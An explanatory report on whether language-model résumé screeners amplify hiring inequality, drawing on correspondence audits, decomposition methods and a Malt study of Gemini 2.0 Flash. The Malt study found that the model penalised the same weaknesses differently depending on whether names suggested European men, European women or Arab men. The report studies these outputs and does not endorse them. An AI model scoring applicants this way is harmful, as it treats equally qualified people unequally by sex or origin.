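# Different standards for different groups: does hiring by language model amplify labour-market inequality?

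## How do language models screen applicants, and what would count as amplifying inequality?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text in reply to instructions in ordinary language. Employers have begun to use them to score, rank and summarise job applications, because a general-purpose model can process the free-form text of a résumé without any training specific to the job. But a model may treat applicants differently according to their sex or ethnic origin, which a first name often reveals.

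Most research on bias in hiring by language model compares averages, asking whether one group scores lower or gets through less often than another. In January 2026, researchers at Malt, a European marketplace for freelance work, published *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026). They found almost no average penalty for minority groups, but the same qualifications moved the score by different amounts depending on the group that a freelancer's name suggested, which a comparison of averages can miss. They wrote that this "may perpetuate and amplify existing labor market inequalities". A screener that copied today's inequality exactly would perpetuate it, but showing that a screener amplifies inequality requires measuring an increase from a starting point.

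### From application to decision

An LLM screener is a large language model that an employer uses to score, rank, shortlist or summarise applicants. Recruitment software, or a recruiter typing into a chat window, combines the job description, the application and an instruction into one text, called the prompt. The instruction determines the form of the model's reply.

In the Malt study, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model already in use on the platform, received a freelancer's profile and a client's project brief and returned a probability of hire on a ten-point scale, with a short explanation. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring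 Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave models two résumés at a time and asked them to pick the better one or neither. An employer that wants a ranked shortlist can remove the "neither" option. A model can also write a summary and leave the judgement to the recruiter, who then works from whatever the summary includes and omits. Unequal treatment is harder to measure in summaries because they contain no number.

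Either a recruiter reads the model's reply alongside the application and decides, or the software applies a cutoff and probably nobody looks at the applicants below it. With a cutoff, a difference of a tenth of a point changes the outcome only for applicants very close to the line. Only a minority of companies seem to have a person review every rejection. In a survey reported by HR Dive, a trade news site, 26% of companies required human oversight for every rejection.

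Much screening software doesn't use an LLM. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies the vendor pymetrics, whose applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5, and with about 2,400 applications per position, a hiring manager was unlikely to consider them further. The cutoff works as it would with an LLM, but the standard has a different source. At pymetrics it comes from the employees the client picked as examples, and the games contain no names. An LLM's standard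 comes from its general training and the wording of the prompt, and the text it reads usually includes the applicant's name. Findings about one kind of tool therefore don't automatically apply to the other.

Usage figures vary widely, and they measure different things. SHRM, an association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed HR staff in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that had adopted AI in HR, and 27% reported its use in recruiting, for tasks such as résumé parsing, interview scheduling and matching candidates to jobs. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reported a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by the company Resume Genius. In that poll, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% named screening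 or ranking applications. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 90% of US employers use algorithms of some kind to screen or rank applicants.

None of these numbers measures the use of LLMs for screening. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models "out of the box", and that individual recruiters do so without their employer's approval. They add that reliable statistics are unavailable because of business secrecy. The number of applicants whom LLMs now screen is unknown, which makes any estimate of the total effect on the labour market uncertain.

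### Two ways to treat groups differently

An evaluation standard is the set of weights and penalties a screener uses to turn an applicant's attributes into a score. Groups can fare differently under it in two ways.

A level difference is a gap in score or selection between groups whose applications are otherwise identical. For example, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of LLM hiring tools, found that the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

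A slope difference is a difference between groups in how much one attribute changes the score. Suppose a job asks for five years of experience, and a screener takes half a point off a man's score for having only one year but a full point off a woman's. A man and a woman with five years each might score exactly the same. The difference appears only when something is missing, so a test that uses nothing but strong résumés would never find it. (In a regression, a slope difference is an interaction term.)

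Researchers look for both with a correspondence audit, in which they submit applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. The method addresses an old problem in labour economics. Survey data may show that Black workers earn less than White workers with the same schooling, but employers see things about applicants that the survey leaves out, so researchers can't establish from the data that employers treated equally qualified people differently. Earlier researchers sent pairs of actors to real interviews, but the actors never matched perfectly, knew what the study was for, and cost a great deal. Paper applications avoid most of these problems. Because the researcher writes the résumés and assigns the names at random, any systematic difference in response must come from the names.

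Audits of human employers depend more on random assignment than audits of language models do. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so researchers send different résumés and rely on the differences averaging out over thousands of them. An LLM can score the same résumé under both names with no memory of the first, so each pair gives a direct comparison. Model audits are also cheap enough to vary experience, skills, price and name in every combination, which is necessary for measuring slope differences and was rarely affordable in field experiments on people.

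### What human employers do

In the best-known correspondence audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs between July 2001 and May 2002. They adapted real job seekers' résumés and typically sent each employer two of higher quality and two of lower quality, giving one résumé in each pair a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Across the 4,870 résumés, the callback rate was 9.65% for White names and 6.45% for Black names. They estimated that a White name increased callbacks by as much as eight additional years of experience would.

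That is a level difference. Their design also let them test how much a better résumé helped each group. The higher-quality résumés had on average nearly a year more experience and fewer employment gaps, and more often listed honours, certificates or languages.

| Callback rate | Lower-quality résumé | Higher-quality résumé | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 8.50% | 10.79% | 2.29 points |
| Black names | 6.19% | 6.70% | 0.51 points |

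The callback gap between the groups widened from 2.3 points among weaker résumés to 4.1 among stronger ones. When Bertrand and Mullainathan ranked the résumés by predicted callback instead of by their own judgement of quality, Black-named applicants did gain 3.2 points from better credentials, but White-named applicants gained 6.4. This slope difference appeared among human recruiters two decades before employers used language models to screen applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that employers seemed to pay less attention to what was on a résumé if the applicant had a Black-sounding name.

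The authors tested each group's gain separately, but chance alone can make a gain significant for one group and not for another. The published rates and sample sizes imply a standard error of about 1.6 points on the 1.8-point difference between the two gains in the table, and about 2 points on the 3.2-point difference in the alternative ranking. Both estimates point in the same direction, but neither is strong evidence that the gains differ. There is no serious doubt about the difference in levels.

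Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. Starting in October 2019, they sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs through the hiring websites of 108 very large US firms, covering up to 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. US regulators assess such gaps with a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and an impact ratio below 0.8 can prompt scrutiny if the gap is also statistically significant. The ratio is about 0.92 for the 108 firms together and 0.67 for the callbacks in Boston and Chicago. Regulators apply the rule job by job, so these pooled ratios only give a sense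 of scale.

Firms varied a lot around the average. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was practically zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women, by amounts that largely cancelled out. Researchers call equal mean scores or selection rates average parity, and here it coexisted with discrimination against both men and women.

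Kline and colleagues also found slope differences by race, but for gender rather than qualifications. A female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 percentage points for White applicants and lowered it by 0.7 points for Black applicants. An associate degree (a two-year college degree) made no measurable difference to contact rates overall, and the estimates for White and Black applicants differed by less than the noise. Of these two experiments, only the older and smaller one supports the claim that human recruiters reward credentials unequally by race.

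Both experiments measure only whether employers contact applicants, and Bertrand and Mullainathan say they cannot convert callbacks into gaps in hiring or pay. The newer baseline may also not be entirely human, since large firms' hiring websites may already use software to filter applications. Kline and colleagues found that contact gaps varied little between the outside companies that run these websites, and they think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why the gap differs between firms. Software could still contribute to the average gap.

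### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification means a rise in inequality above a stated baseline. There are at least three possible baselines, and the same screener can increase inequality relative to one and reduce it relative to another. Suppose a firm uses an LLM that advances 30% of one group's applicants and 26% of another's, a gap of four percentage points. The firm's recruiters used to advance 30% and 24%, so the model has narrowed the gap they left. Judging everyone by a single standard would advance 30% and 28%, because the second group's applicants have somewhat less experience, so the model's gap is double the one that standard would leave. The model's gap was three points a year ago, so inequality has grown since then.

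**Human screening.** By this standard, a model amplifies inequality if it treats groups more unequally than the people it replaces. The cleanest evidence would come from giving recruiters and a model the same applications for the same jobs. Hoffmann and colleagues explain how their experiment could be extended to do this, by showing recruiters the profiles and briefs they gave the model, but they leave it to future work. Gao and colleagues instead compare their models' gaps with published ones from field experiments. The result can depend on which published figure they use. For Kline and colleagues, they use 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation, but the original study's headline figure is 2.1. A model with a two-point gap is worse than human employers by the first figure and about the same by the second. The result also depends on which employer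 buys the model, because discrimination is spread unevenly across firms.

Castleman and colleagues object to using human decisions as a yardstick because recruiters are biased and often wrong. That is a good reason not to use recruiters' decisions to measure who deserves the job, but it doesn't apply here, where the only question is whether replacing recruiters makes inequality worse. The comparison does have to cover slopes as well as averages, and existing experiments have measured the human slopes less precisely than any other part of the baseline.

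Groups of real applicants differ in experience, schooling and other attributes, often because of earlier inequality, and even a screener that applied one standard to everybody would pass some of this on. The part of a score gap that arises this way is the composition gap. The rest is the standards gap, which comes from judging the same attributes differently by group. With the composition gap as the baseline, a screener amplifies inequality if its standards gap adds to it, regardless of what recruiters did before. A correspondence audit can reveal that standards differ, but not how much this adds among real applicants, because it gives both groups identical attributes and so sets the composition gap to zero by design. Measuring that requires records of real applicants with their group, attributes and scores, since a harsh penalty for missing experience barely lowers a group's average score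 if hardly anyone in it lacks experience.

**The gap at an earlier date.** Most people perhaps take "amplify" to mean that inequality grows over time. Testing for this requires repeated measurement of who gets interviews, jobs and pay, along with comparable employers that did not adopt an LLM, so that a recession or a change in the applicant pool is not mistaken for an effect of the model. The human experiments illustrate the difficulty. Kline and colleagues could not reject a constant racial gap across the five waves of their study, even though overall contact rates swung sharply with the pandemic. Over the two decades between the two experiments, the gap fell from 3.2 percentage points to 2.1, or from 50% to 9% of the Black contact rate. These figures do not establish a trend, because the later study covered only very large firms, which may discriminate less, and its applicants heard back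 almost three times as often, which shrinks any proportional gap.

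## How can two groups receive the same average score under different standards?

A screener can give men and women the same average score while judging them by different standards, if it penalises one group less than the other for one weakness and more for another, and the differences cancel out. Whether they cancel out depends on how common each weakness is, so two groups that score equally in a test can score unequally in a real pool of applicants.

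### The standard as an equation

Researchers can describe an evaluation standard with a regression, a formula that predicts the score from the applicant's attributes. To let the standard differ between groups, they add terms that apply to one group only:

score = α + θ·Group + Σβx + Σφ(x·Group) + ε

Let Group be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let each x be 1 if the applicant has a particular weakness and 0 if not. Σ means the sum over all the weaknesses.

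- α is the score of a man with no weaknesses.
- θ is the difference in score between a woman with no weaknesses and a man with none. It is a level difference for that one kind of applicant.
- Each β is the effect of one weakness on a man's score, such as −2 for too little experience.
- Each φ is the additional effect of that weakness if the applicant is a woman, so her full penalty is β + φ. These are the slope differences.
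- ε is whatever the formula misses, such as random variation between runs, or two weaknesses that together cost more than the sum of their separate penalties.

Hoffmann and colleagues used an equation of this form in the Malt study. They point out that it gives the same slope differences as fitting a separate regression to each group and subtracting the coefficients, but it also lets researchers test whether the differences could be due to chance.

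A negative φ means a harsher penalty for women if x marks a weakness. If x marks a strength, it means that women gain less from having it and therefore lose less by lacking it. An illustration in the appendix of the Malt study reverses these meanings, but the study's main results are interpreted correctly because they code departures from an ideal profile.

Now suppose that both groups have the same mix of weaknesses, as they do in a correspondence audit. The α and β terms cancel, which leaves

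women's average − men's average = θ + Σφx̄

where x̄ is the share of applicants with each weakness. Average parity requires only that this sum be zero. With ten attributes there are eleven unknown numbers (θ and ten φs) and a single condition on them, so the separate terms can be large as long as they cancel.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a screener deducts points for two weaknesses, a weak reputation and low experience. Men and women both start at 8. A man loses 1.0 for a weak reputation and 2.0 for low experience, while a woman loses 1.4 and 1.6. In each group, half the applicants have a weak reputation and half have low experience. The two weaknesses are independent, so each row of this table covers a quarter of the applicants.

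| Applicant | Man's score | Woman's score |
|---|---|---|
| No weakness | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Weak reputation only | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Low experience only | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Both | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| **Average** | **6.5** | **6.5** |

In the regression, θ is 0 and φ is −0.4 for reputation and +0.4 for experience. Half of −0.4 plus half of +0.4 is zero, so the averages match. An audit that used only excellent applicants, or only applicants with both weaknesses, would find no difference.

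The zero for θ depends on taking the flawless applicant as the reference. From the same scores, a researcher who treated a weak reputation as the normal case would report a θ of −0.4, and one who treated low experience as normal would report +0.4. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, describes the general problem that the choice of base category changes how much of the group difference is assigned to the group term and how much to the slopes. A finding that a model has "no baseline penalty" for women therefore applies only to women who match the reference applicant.

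The equal averages also depend on the mix of applicants. Suppose 60% of each group has a weak reputation and only 20% has low experience. Men now average 7.0 and women 6.84, although the two groups still have identical attributes and the screener has not changed. Hoffmann and colleagues built their test profiles from every combination of attribute values, so each level of experience is equally common. They accepted that these profiles would not resemble the platform's real population, because an even mix is the best way to isolate each penalty. But the near-zero average gap they found is therefore specific to that mix.

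### Cutoffs turn equal averages into unequal selection

Equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates. With half of each group having each weakness, the invented screener gives these results:

| Cutoff | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 6.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 6.2 | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |

Among applicants with exactly one weakness, women score 6.6 or 6.4, close to the average, while men score 7.0 or 6.0. Moving the cutoff from 6.5 to either 6.2 or 6.8 therefore changes the outcome for a quarter of the women and none of the men. A vendor could test the screener at 6.5 and report equal pass rates, and a client using the same model could then raise the cutoff to 6.8 and fail the four-fifths rule.

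Shortlists of a fixed length have the same problem, because the number of places determines the cutoff score. With 200 men and 200 women in the pool, a shortlist of 100 contains 50 of each. A shortlist of 150 contains 100 men and 50 women, one of 200 contains 100 of each, and one of 250 contains 100 men and 150 women. An employer with few applicants per vacancy and an employer with many could therefore see opposite biases from the same tool.

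The example exaggerates the swings because it has only a few possible scores and large differences in penalties. Real applications vary in many more ways, which smooths out the swings, and the slope differences in the Malt study were mostly hundredths of a point.

### When different standards widen a gap

So far the men and women in the example have had the same weaknesses, but real groups often differ. Suppose that 70% of women have a weak reputation, perhaps because clients hired fewer of them in the past, leaving them with fewer reviews. Half of women still have low experience, and the men are as before. Women now average 6.22, 0.28 below men.

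If the screener applied the men's penalties to everyone, women would average 6.3 and the gap would be 0.20, which is the composition gap. The other 0.08 is the standards gap, so the different standards amplify the inequality that a single standard would have passed on.

Suppose instead that 70% of women have low experience and 50% have a weak reputation. Women would score 0.40 below men under the men's penalties, but they score only 0.32 below under their own, so the different standards reduce the inequality in this case.

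The model is the same in both pools. Its different standards amplify the gap if it penalises women more than men for a weakness that women have more often, and dampen the gap if it penalises them less. In these two pools, the standards gap equals the extra share of women with the weakness times the extra penalty they receive for it, which is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for reputation and 0.2 × −0.4 = −0.08 for experience. This formula works only because the two standards give equal averages for the men's mix of weaknesses. Where they don't, as in the pool with 60% weak reputations and 20% low experience, there is a standards gap even though women and men have each weakness equally often.

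To establish whether a screener amplifies a gap, we therefore need to know what share of real applicants have each weakness, as well as which penalties are harsher or gentler.

Economists have long split wage gaps in the same way. The method is called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published it in 1973. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the idea further back, to a method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for comparing rates between populations. With the men's standard as the common one, and in the notation used above, the decomposition is

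men's average − women's average = Σβ(x̄ₘ − x̄𝓌) − (θ + Σφx̄𝓌)

where x̄ₘ and x̄𝓌 are the shares of men and women with each weakness. The first part is the composition gap and the rest is the standards gap. Kitagawa's version needs only the size of each category and the rate within it. An employer could publish selection rates by group and by level of experience, for example, and outsiders could decompose the gap without seeing anyone's application.

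### Which single standard?

The split between the composition gap and the standards gap depends on which standard is used as the common one, which Oaxaca called an "index number problem". In the pool where 70% of women have a weak reputation, using the women's penalties as the common standard makes the composition gap 0.28 and the standards gap zero, so the total stays the same but the amplification disappears. Some researchers use a three-part version that reports the disputed 0.08 separately, as an interaction that exists only because the groups differ in both their attributes and their penalties.

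The choice can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 30% of men and 70% of women have a weak reputation, and half of each have low experience. The gap is 0.48, and it splits like this:

| Common standard | Composition gap | Standards gap |
|---|---|---|
| Men's penalties | 0.40 | +0.08 |
| Women's penalties | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| Halfway between | 0.48 | 0 |

Anyone who says that a screener amplifies the composition gap has to specify which single standard they mean. Jann lists several candidates from research on wages: one group's coefficients, a simple average of both groups' coefficients, an average weighted by group size, or the coefficients from a regression on both groups together. The last can hide discrimination. If women are paid less and also have less schooling, a regression that omits sex will attribute part of the penalty for being a woman to schooling. Jann therefore recommends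 always including a term for the group in that regression.

Another option for a language model is the standard it applies to applications without names. This has the advantage that an employer could actually adopt it, although other details in the text can still reveal the applicant's sex.

Jann warns that in a study of wages, the standards gap also includes the effect of everything the researcher did not observe. A language model, however, scores only the text, which the researcher also has. The researcher can take women's real applications, replace the names and other signs of sex with men's, and score them again. The average change in score is the standards gap, with the men's standard as the common one, and the rest of the original gap is composition. This needs no regression or list of attributes. Repeating it with men's applications, changed to look like women's, gives the split under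 the women's standard. Comparing the two splits shows whether the choice of common standard matters.

This only works if the applications are realistic. *PopResume* (2026), which evaluates four language models that score résumés from 0 to 100, uses a dataset meant to be representative of the population, whereas the Malt study used evenly mixed profiles.

A decomposition of average scores still doesn't determine who gets selected. Men pass at a rate of 50% at all three cutoffs in the worked example. The rates for women are:

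| Women with weak reputation / low experience | Penalties applied to women | Cutoff 6.8 | Cutoff 6.5 | Cutoff 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 50% | Men's | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% / 50% | Women's | 15% | 50% | 65% |
| 50% / 70% | Men's | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% / 70% | Women's | 15% | 30% | 65% |

In the first pool, the different standards widen the gap in average scores, but at a cutoff of 6.2 they cause women to pass at a higher rate than men. In the second pool, they halve the share of women who pass at a cutoff of 6.8, even though they narrow the gap in average scores. To find out whether a screener amplifies inequality in selection, a researcher therefore has to repeat the decomposition with selection rates at the employer's actual cutoff.

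### Differences in spread

In the original example, women's scores are slightly less spread out than men's (a standard deviation of 1.06 versus 1.12). Economists have worried about differences in spread for decades because these differences can produce false evidence of discrimination in a correspondence audit or hide real discrimination.

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made this criticism in 1993. An employer reading a résumé has to guess at what it leaves out, and invites the applicant if the résumé and the guess together clear some threshold. Suppose the employer expects the missing part to be equally good on average in both groups, but more variable in one. If the researcher sends weak résumés, an applicant clears the threshold only if the missing part is unusually good, which is more common in the variable group. If the résumés are strong, an applicant fails only if the missing part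 is unusually bad, which is also more common in that group. The audit therefore finds a preference for one group or the other depending on how good the résumés are.

Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, illustrates this with an employer who uses the same threshold for everyone and normal distributions with a variance of 2.25 in one group and 1 in the other. A résumé one point below the threshold succeeds 25% of the time in the more variable group and 16% of the time in the other. One point above it, the rates are 75% and 84%.

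Heckman thought this might explain the results of the earlier audits with pairs of actors. In Washington, the White applicant alone got the job in 19.1% of the audits and the Black applicant alone in 5.8%. In Denver, the figures were 4.8% and 8.3%. He argued that the quality of the applications could produce such patterns, and audits rarely reported that quality.

In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark (2012) proposed a remedy that uses résumés of varying quality. If what the résumé leaves out varies more in one group, every qualification on the résumé has less effect on that group's chances, by the same proportion. A researcher can estimate that proportion and correct for it, but only by assuming that employers give at least some qualifications the same weight for both groups.

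Neumark applied this to the data that Bertrand and Mullainathan had collected in Boston and Chicago. Using all the qualifications together, he estimated that the missing part was 15% to 37% more variable for Black names, depending on the specification, although none of these estimates differed significantly from equal variability. In the same specifications, employers' lower valuation of Black applicants lowered their callback rate by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, and the greater variability partly offset this. An ordinary analysis put the gap at about 3 points, which understates the discrimination if the correction is right.

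Differences in employers' uncertainty could also explain the finding that better credentials helped Black-named applicants less. Employers may have given credentials the same weight for everyone but been less certain about Black applicants' other qualities. If so, each qualification should lose the same proportion of its influence for Black applicants. Neumark tested this prediction and could not reject it.

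Unequal uncertainty can't explain every difference in slope, because it shrinks or stretches all of a group's penalties together. In the worked example, women's penalties are 1.4 times men's for reputation but 0.8 times men's for experience. Unequal uncertainty couldn't make one penalty harsher and the other gentler, so a mixed pattern like this is better evidence of different standards than a uniform pattern would be.

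The criticism is weaker for numerical scores than for callbacks. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes, such as price quotes, because there is no threshold. A score on a ten-point scale is similar, but a prompt that asks for "yes" or "no" reintroduces the threshold. The Malt study may fall in between, because its scores were probabilities of hire, and a model imitating an uncertain client could give the groups different slopes for the reason Heckman and Siegelman described.

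*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for both "level bias", a difference in average outcomes, and "spread bias", a difference in their variance. The researchers removed every indication of the applicant's sex from 300 real résumés in healthcare, finance and construction, then made three versions of each: one labelled male, one labelled female and one with no label. Ten models scored the versions, and the researchers ranked the three scores for each résumé. For seven models, the male versions ranked significantly lower in at least one industry, but no model showed a significant difference in spread.

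Tests of level and spread can both miss different standards. If the invented screener scored each unlabelled résumé halfway between its male and female versions, the male version would rank first of the three when the only weakness was a weak reputation and last when it was low experience. The female version would do the reverse, so the two would have the same average rank and the same variance. The distributions of raw scores can match too. If women lost 2.0 for a weak reputation and 1.0 for low experience, the reverse of men's penalties, a quarter of each group would get each of the scores 8, 7, 6 and 5. The same share of men and women would pass any cutoff, but a man with a weak reputation would score one point more than a woman with the same record.

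Wang and colleagues did test one difference in slope, for résumé length. They cut the résumés to roughly 10%, 40% and 60% of their content and checked whether the gap between the male and female versions changed. For eight models it did not change significantly. With Claude 3 Sonnet, men ranked lower relative to women as the résumé got shorter, and with Llama 3 8B they ranked higher. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these two models use sex to fill in missing information. The test provides little evidence about particular weaknesses, especially since the sample consisted of detailed, high-quality résumés by professional writers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

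### What common fairness criteria would detect

Computer scientists have proposed many definitions of a fair classifier. Three of the best known are:

- **Demographic parity:** the same share of each group passes.
- **Equalized odds:** suitable applicants are equally likely to pass whatever their group, and so are unsuitable applicants.
- **Calibration:** applicants with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group.

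Checking demographic parity requires only the screener's decisions, while checking the other two requires knowing who is suitable. Suppose the men's scores in the original example are accurate for everybody, so a score of 7.0 means a 70% chance of being suitable. A woman with only a weak reputation then also has a 70% chance, although the screener gives her 6.6.

| Share who pass (men / women) | Cutoff 6.8 | Cutoff 6.5 | Cutoff 6.2 |
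|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50% / 25% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 75% |
| Suitable applicants | 58% / 31% | 58% / 58% | 58% / 81% |
| Unsuitable applicants | 36% / 14% | 36% / 36% | 36% / 64% |

Demographic parity and equalized odds both fail at cutoffs of 6.8 and 6.2, but both hold at 6.5. At 6.5, the same kinds of men and women pass, so neither criterion would reveal that the screener scores them differently.

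A calibration check doesn't depend on a cutoff and could in principle detect the problem at any score. Women who score 6.6 are suitable more often than their score implies, and women who score 6.4 are suitable less often. But researchers usually check calibration by grouping scores into bands, and between 6 and 7 exactly 65% of the men and 65% of the women are suitable. Detecting the difference would require narrower bands with enough applicants in each.

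A screener can also be perfectly calibrated while applying different standards to men and women. If a weak reputation predicted worse work from women than from men, and low experience predicted worse work from men than from women, the screener's scores could be accurate for both groups. Applying the men's penalties to women would then make the women's scores less accurate. Calibration doesn't settle the legal and ethical question of whether accuracy could justify treating applicants differently.

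Castleman and colleagues don't need data on who turned out to be suitable, because they construct pairs of résumés whose relative qualifications they already know. A fair screener should rarely rate a candidate above their actual qualifications, and should do so about equally often for each group. When two candidates are equally qualified, it should choose members of each group about equally often.

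The invented screener would pass the check on equally qualified pairs if the auditor pooled the results. It always picks the man when both candidates have a weak reputation, because he scores 7.0 and she scores 6.6, and it always picks the woman when both have low experience. The remaining pairs are ties, so overall each sex wins equally often. The bias becomes visible only when the auditor separates the pairs by type of weakness. It then looks much larger than it did in the scores, because a difference of 0.4 points decides each of those comparisons.

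## What did the experiment that reported different standards find?

Hoffmann and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash because their employer, Malt, already used it, it was cheap enough for a large experiment, and it could work in French. They call the study an early-stage position paper. They first presented it in September 2025 at RecSys in HR, a workshop in Prague. According to the workshop's *Call for Papers* (2025), submissions were to receive double-blind review by at least two committee members.

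### One job, thousands of freelancers

Every brief asked for a full-stack developer, who builds both the visible part of a website and the software behind it. The project lasted six months, paid €400 a day, and required at least five years of experience and a particular set of programming tools. Full-stack developers in France are the largest market on the platform, and about 90% of them have men's first names. The briefs differed only in the recruiter's sex, the size of the company, whether the client allowed remote work, and whether the work was full-time or three days a week. Each of these had two options, which makes 16 briefs.

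The freelancers' profiles varied much more:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| First name | European man, European woman, Arab man |
| Experience | 1, 5 or 9 years |
| Skills | exact match, close substitute, distant |
| Reputation on Malt | no projects; one or five projects, each with or without a badge |
| Daily rate | €300, €350, €400, €450 or €500 |
| Education | bachelor's or master's degree |
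| Availability | full-time or part-time; on-site or remote |
| Past employer | large or small; banking or e-commerce |

The researchers left out Arab women because the platform has so few among its developers. They report 10,800 profiles, one for every combination, but the values in the table give 21,600 combinations, and they don't explain the difference. Perhaps one of the two-option attributes did not vary independently of the others.

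The women's profiles signalled gender through more than the name. The sample profile in the paper belongs to a freelancer called Marie, whose job title is also in the feminine form, as French job titles often are. The Arab men's profiles apparently differed from the European men's only in the first name.

The researchers paired every profile with every brief, which gave 172,800 combinations. They submitted each one to the model three times, in French, and averaged the scores. The prompt told the model that it was an expert in matching freelancers with projects on Malt. It contained nothing about fairness, because the researchers wanted to see the model's default behaviour. They also set the model's randomness to the minimum, and only 2.48% of the combinations received different scores on different runs.

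The model estimated the probability of hiring, out of ten, which is not quite the same as judging merit. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the model might have factored in whether the freelancer would accept the job. It might also have been predicting what clients usually do, including any prejudice they have. The freelancer with the lower score is worse off in either case, but in the second the model would be imitating human discrimination.

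### What moved the score

Scores ran from 3 to 9, centred on 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The regression measures everything against a European man with a master's degree who fits the brief in every respect and has a strong reputation on the platform. For each attribute, this table gives the largest change in score from that ideal:

| Departure from the ideal profile | Change in score |
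|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No projects on the platform | −1.19 |
| Distant skills | −0.69 |
| Daily rate off target | −0.52 |
| Wants remote work when the client requires on-site | −0.50 |
| Wants part-time work | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arab man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

A single completed project roughly halved the reputation penalty, to −0.56. Rates above or below the target lowered the score. In one justification, the model wrote that a rate below the offer "may indicate limited experience".

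Adding up the penalties accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. A random forest, which can also capture combinations of attributes, accounted for only 93%. The language model therefore behaved almost as if it made a fixed deduction for each penalised attribute, and on average a name had almost no effect on the score.

### The same weakness at different prices

The researchers then let each deduction differ by group. An ideal European woman scored the same as an ideal European man. European women lost fewer points than European men for lacking experience, having only a bachelor's degree or charging more than the client's target, but more for having worked in a different industry from the client's or charging too little. For women, the text mostly gives the direction of these differences, not their size. Freelancers in general lose only about 0.05 points for an industry mismatch, so even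 a much larger deduction would have little effect.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that high rates may hurt women's chances less than men's because of an assumption in the model that clients can bargain women's rates down, or that women lack confidence. The experiment can't test either explanation.

This table gives more figures for Arab men. Its last column adds the baseline difference of −0.026 to the difference for each weakness, which gives the gap between an Arab and a European man whose identical profiles have only that weakness.

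| Weakness | Usual penalty | Difference for an Arab man | Arab man's score minus European man's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | −0.026 |
| Less experience than required | −2.25 | +0.071 | +0.045 |
| No projects | −1.19 | −0.068 | −0.094 |
| Five projects but no badge | −0.31 | −0.039 | −0.065 |
| Rate €100 below target | −0.48 | +0.033 | +0.007 |
| Wants remote work, client requires on-site | −0.50 | +0.029 | +0.003 |
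| Distant skills | −0.69 | +0.019 | −0.007 |

(The usual penalties for a missing badge and a low rate follow from percentages in the paper. The paper says that the model "more generously rewarded" low rates from Arab men, but low rates lower everybody's score, so the +0.033 is a smaller penalty and not a reward.)

An Arab man who is short of experience comes out slightly ahead of his European counterpart, but one with no projects comes out behind. An Arab man at the very start of his career probably has both weaknesses, and the two differences then nearly cancel. He ends up 0.023 points behind, about the same as if he had neither weakness. Among the profiles these figures describe, the gap is largest for an experienced developer who is new to the platform. A bachelor's degree would widen that gap by another 0.011 points, to 0.105.

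For Arab men, the penalty for having no projects is about 6% larger and the penalty for missing experience is about 3% smaller. Greater uncertainty about them as a group would not produce this mixed pattern on its own.

The average difference between Arab and European men was nearly zero because these effects largely offset each other. A third of the profiles had only one year of experience, so the leniency on experience raised the Arab men's average by about 0.024 points, nearly offsetting the baseline penalty of 0.026. A fifth had no projects, which lowered the average by about 0.014, and smaller differences in both directions account for the rest. Among the profiles with enough experience, Arab men would have averaged roughly 0.02 points less than European men. A client who wants five years of experience would presumably choose from these freelancers.

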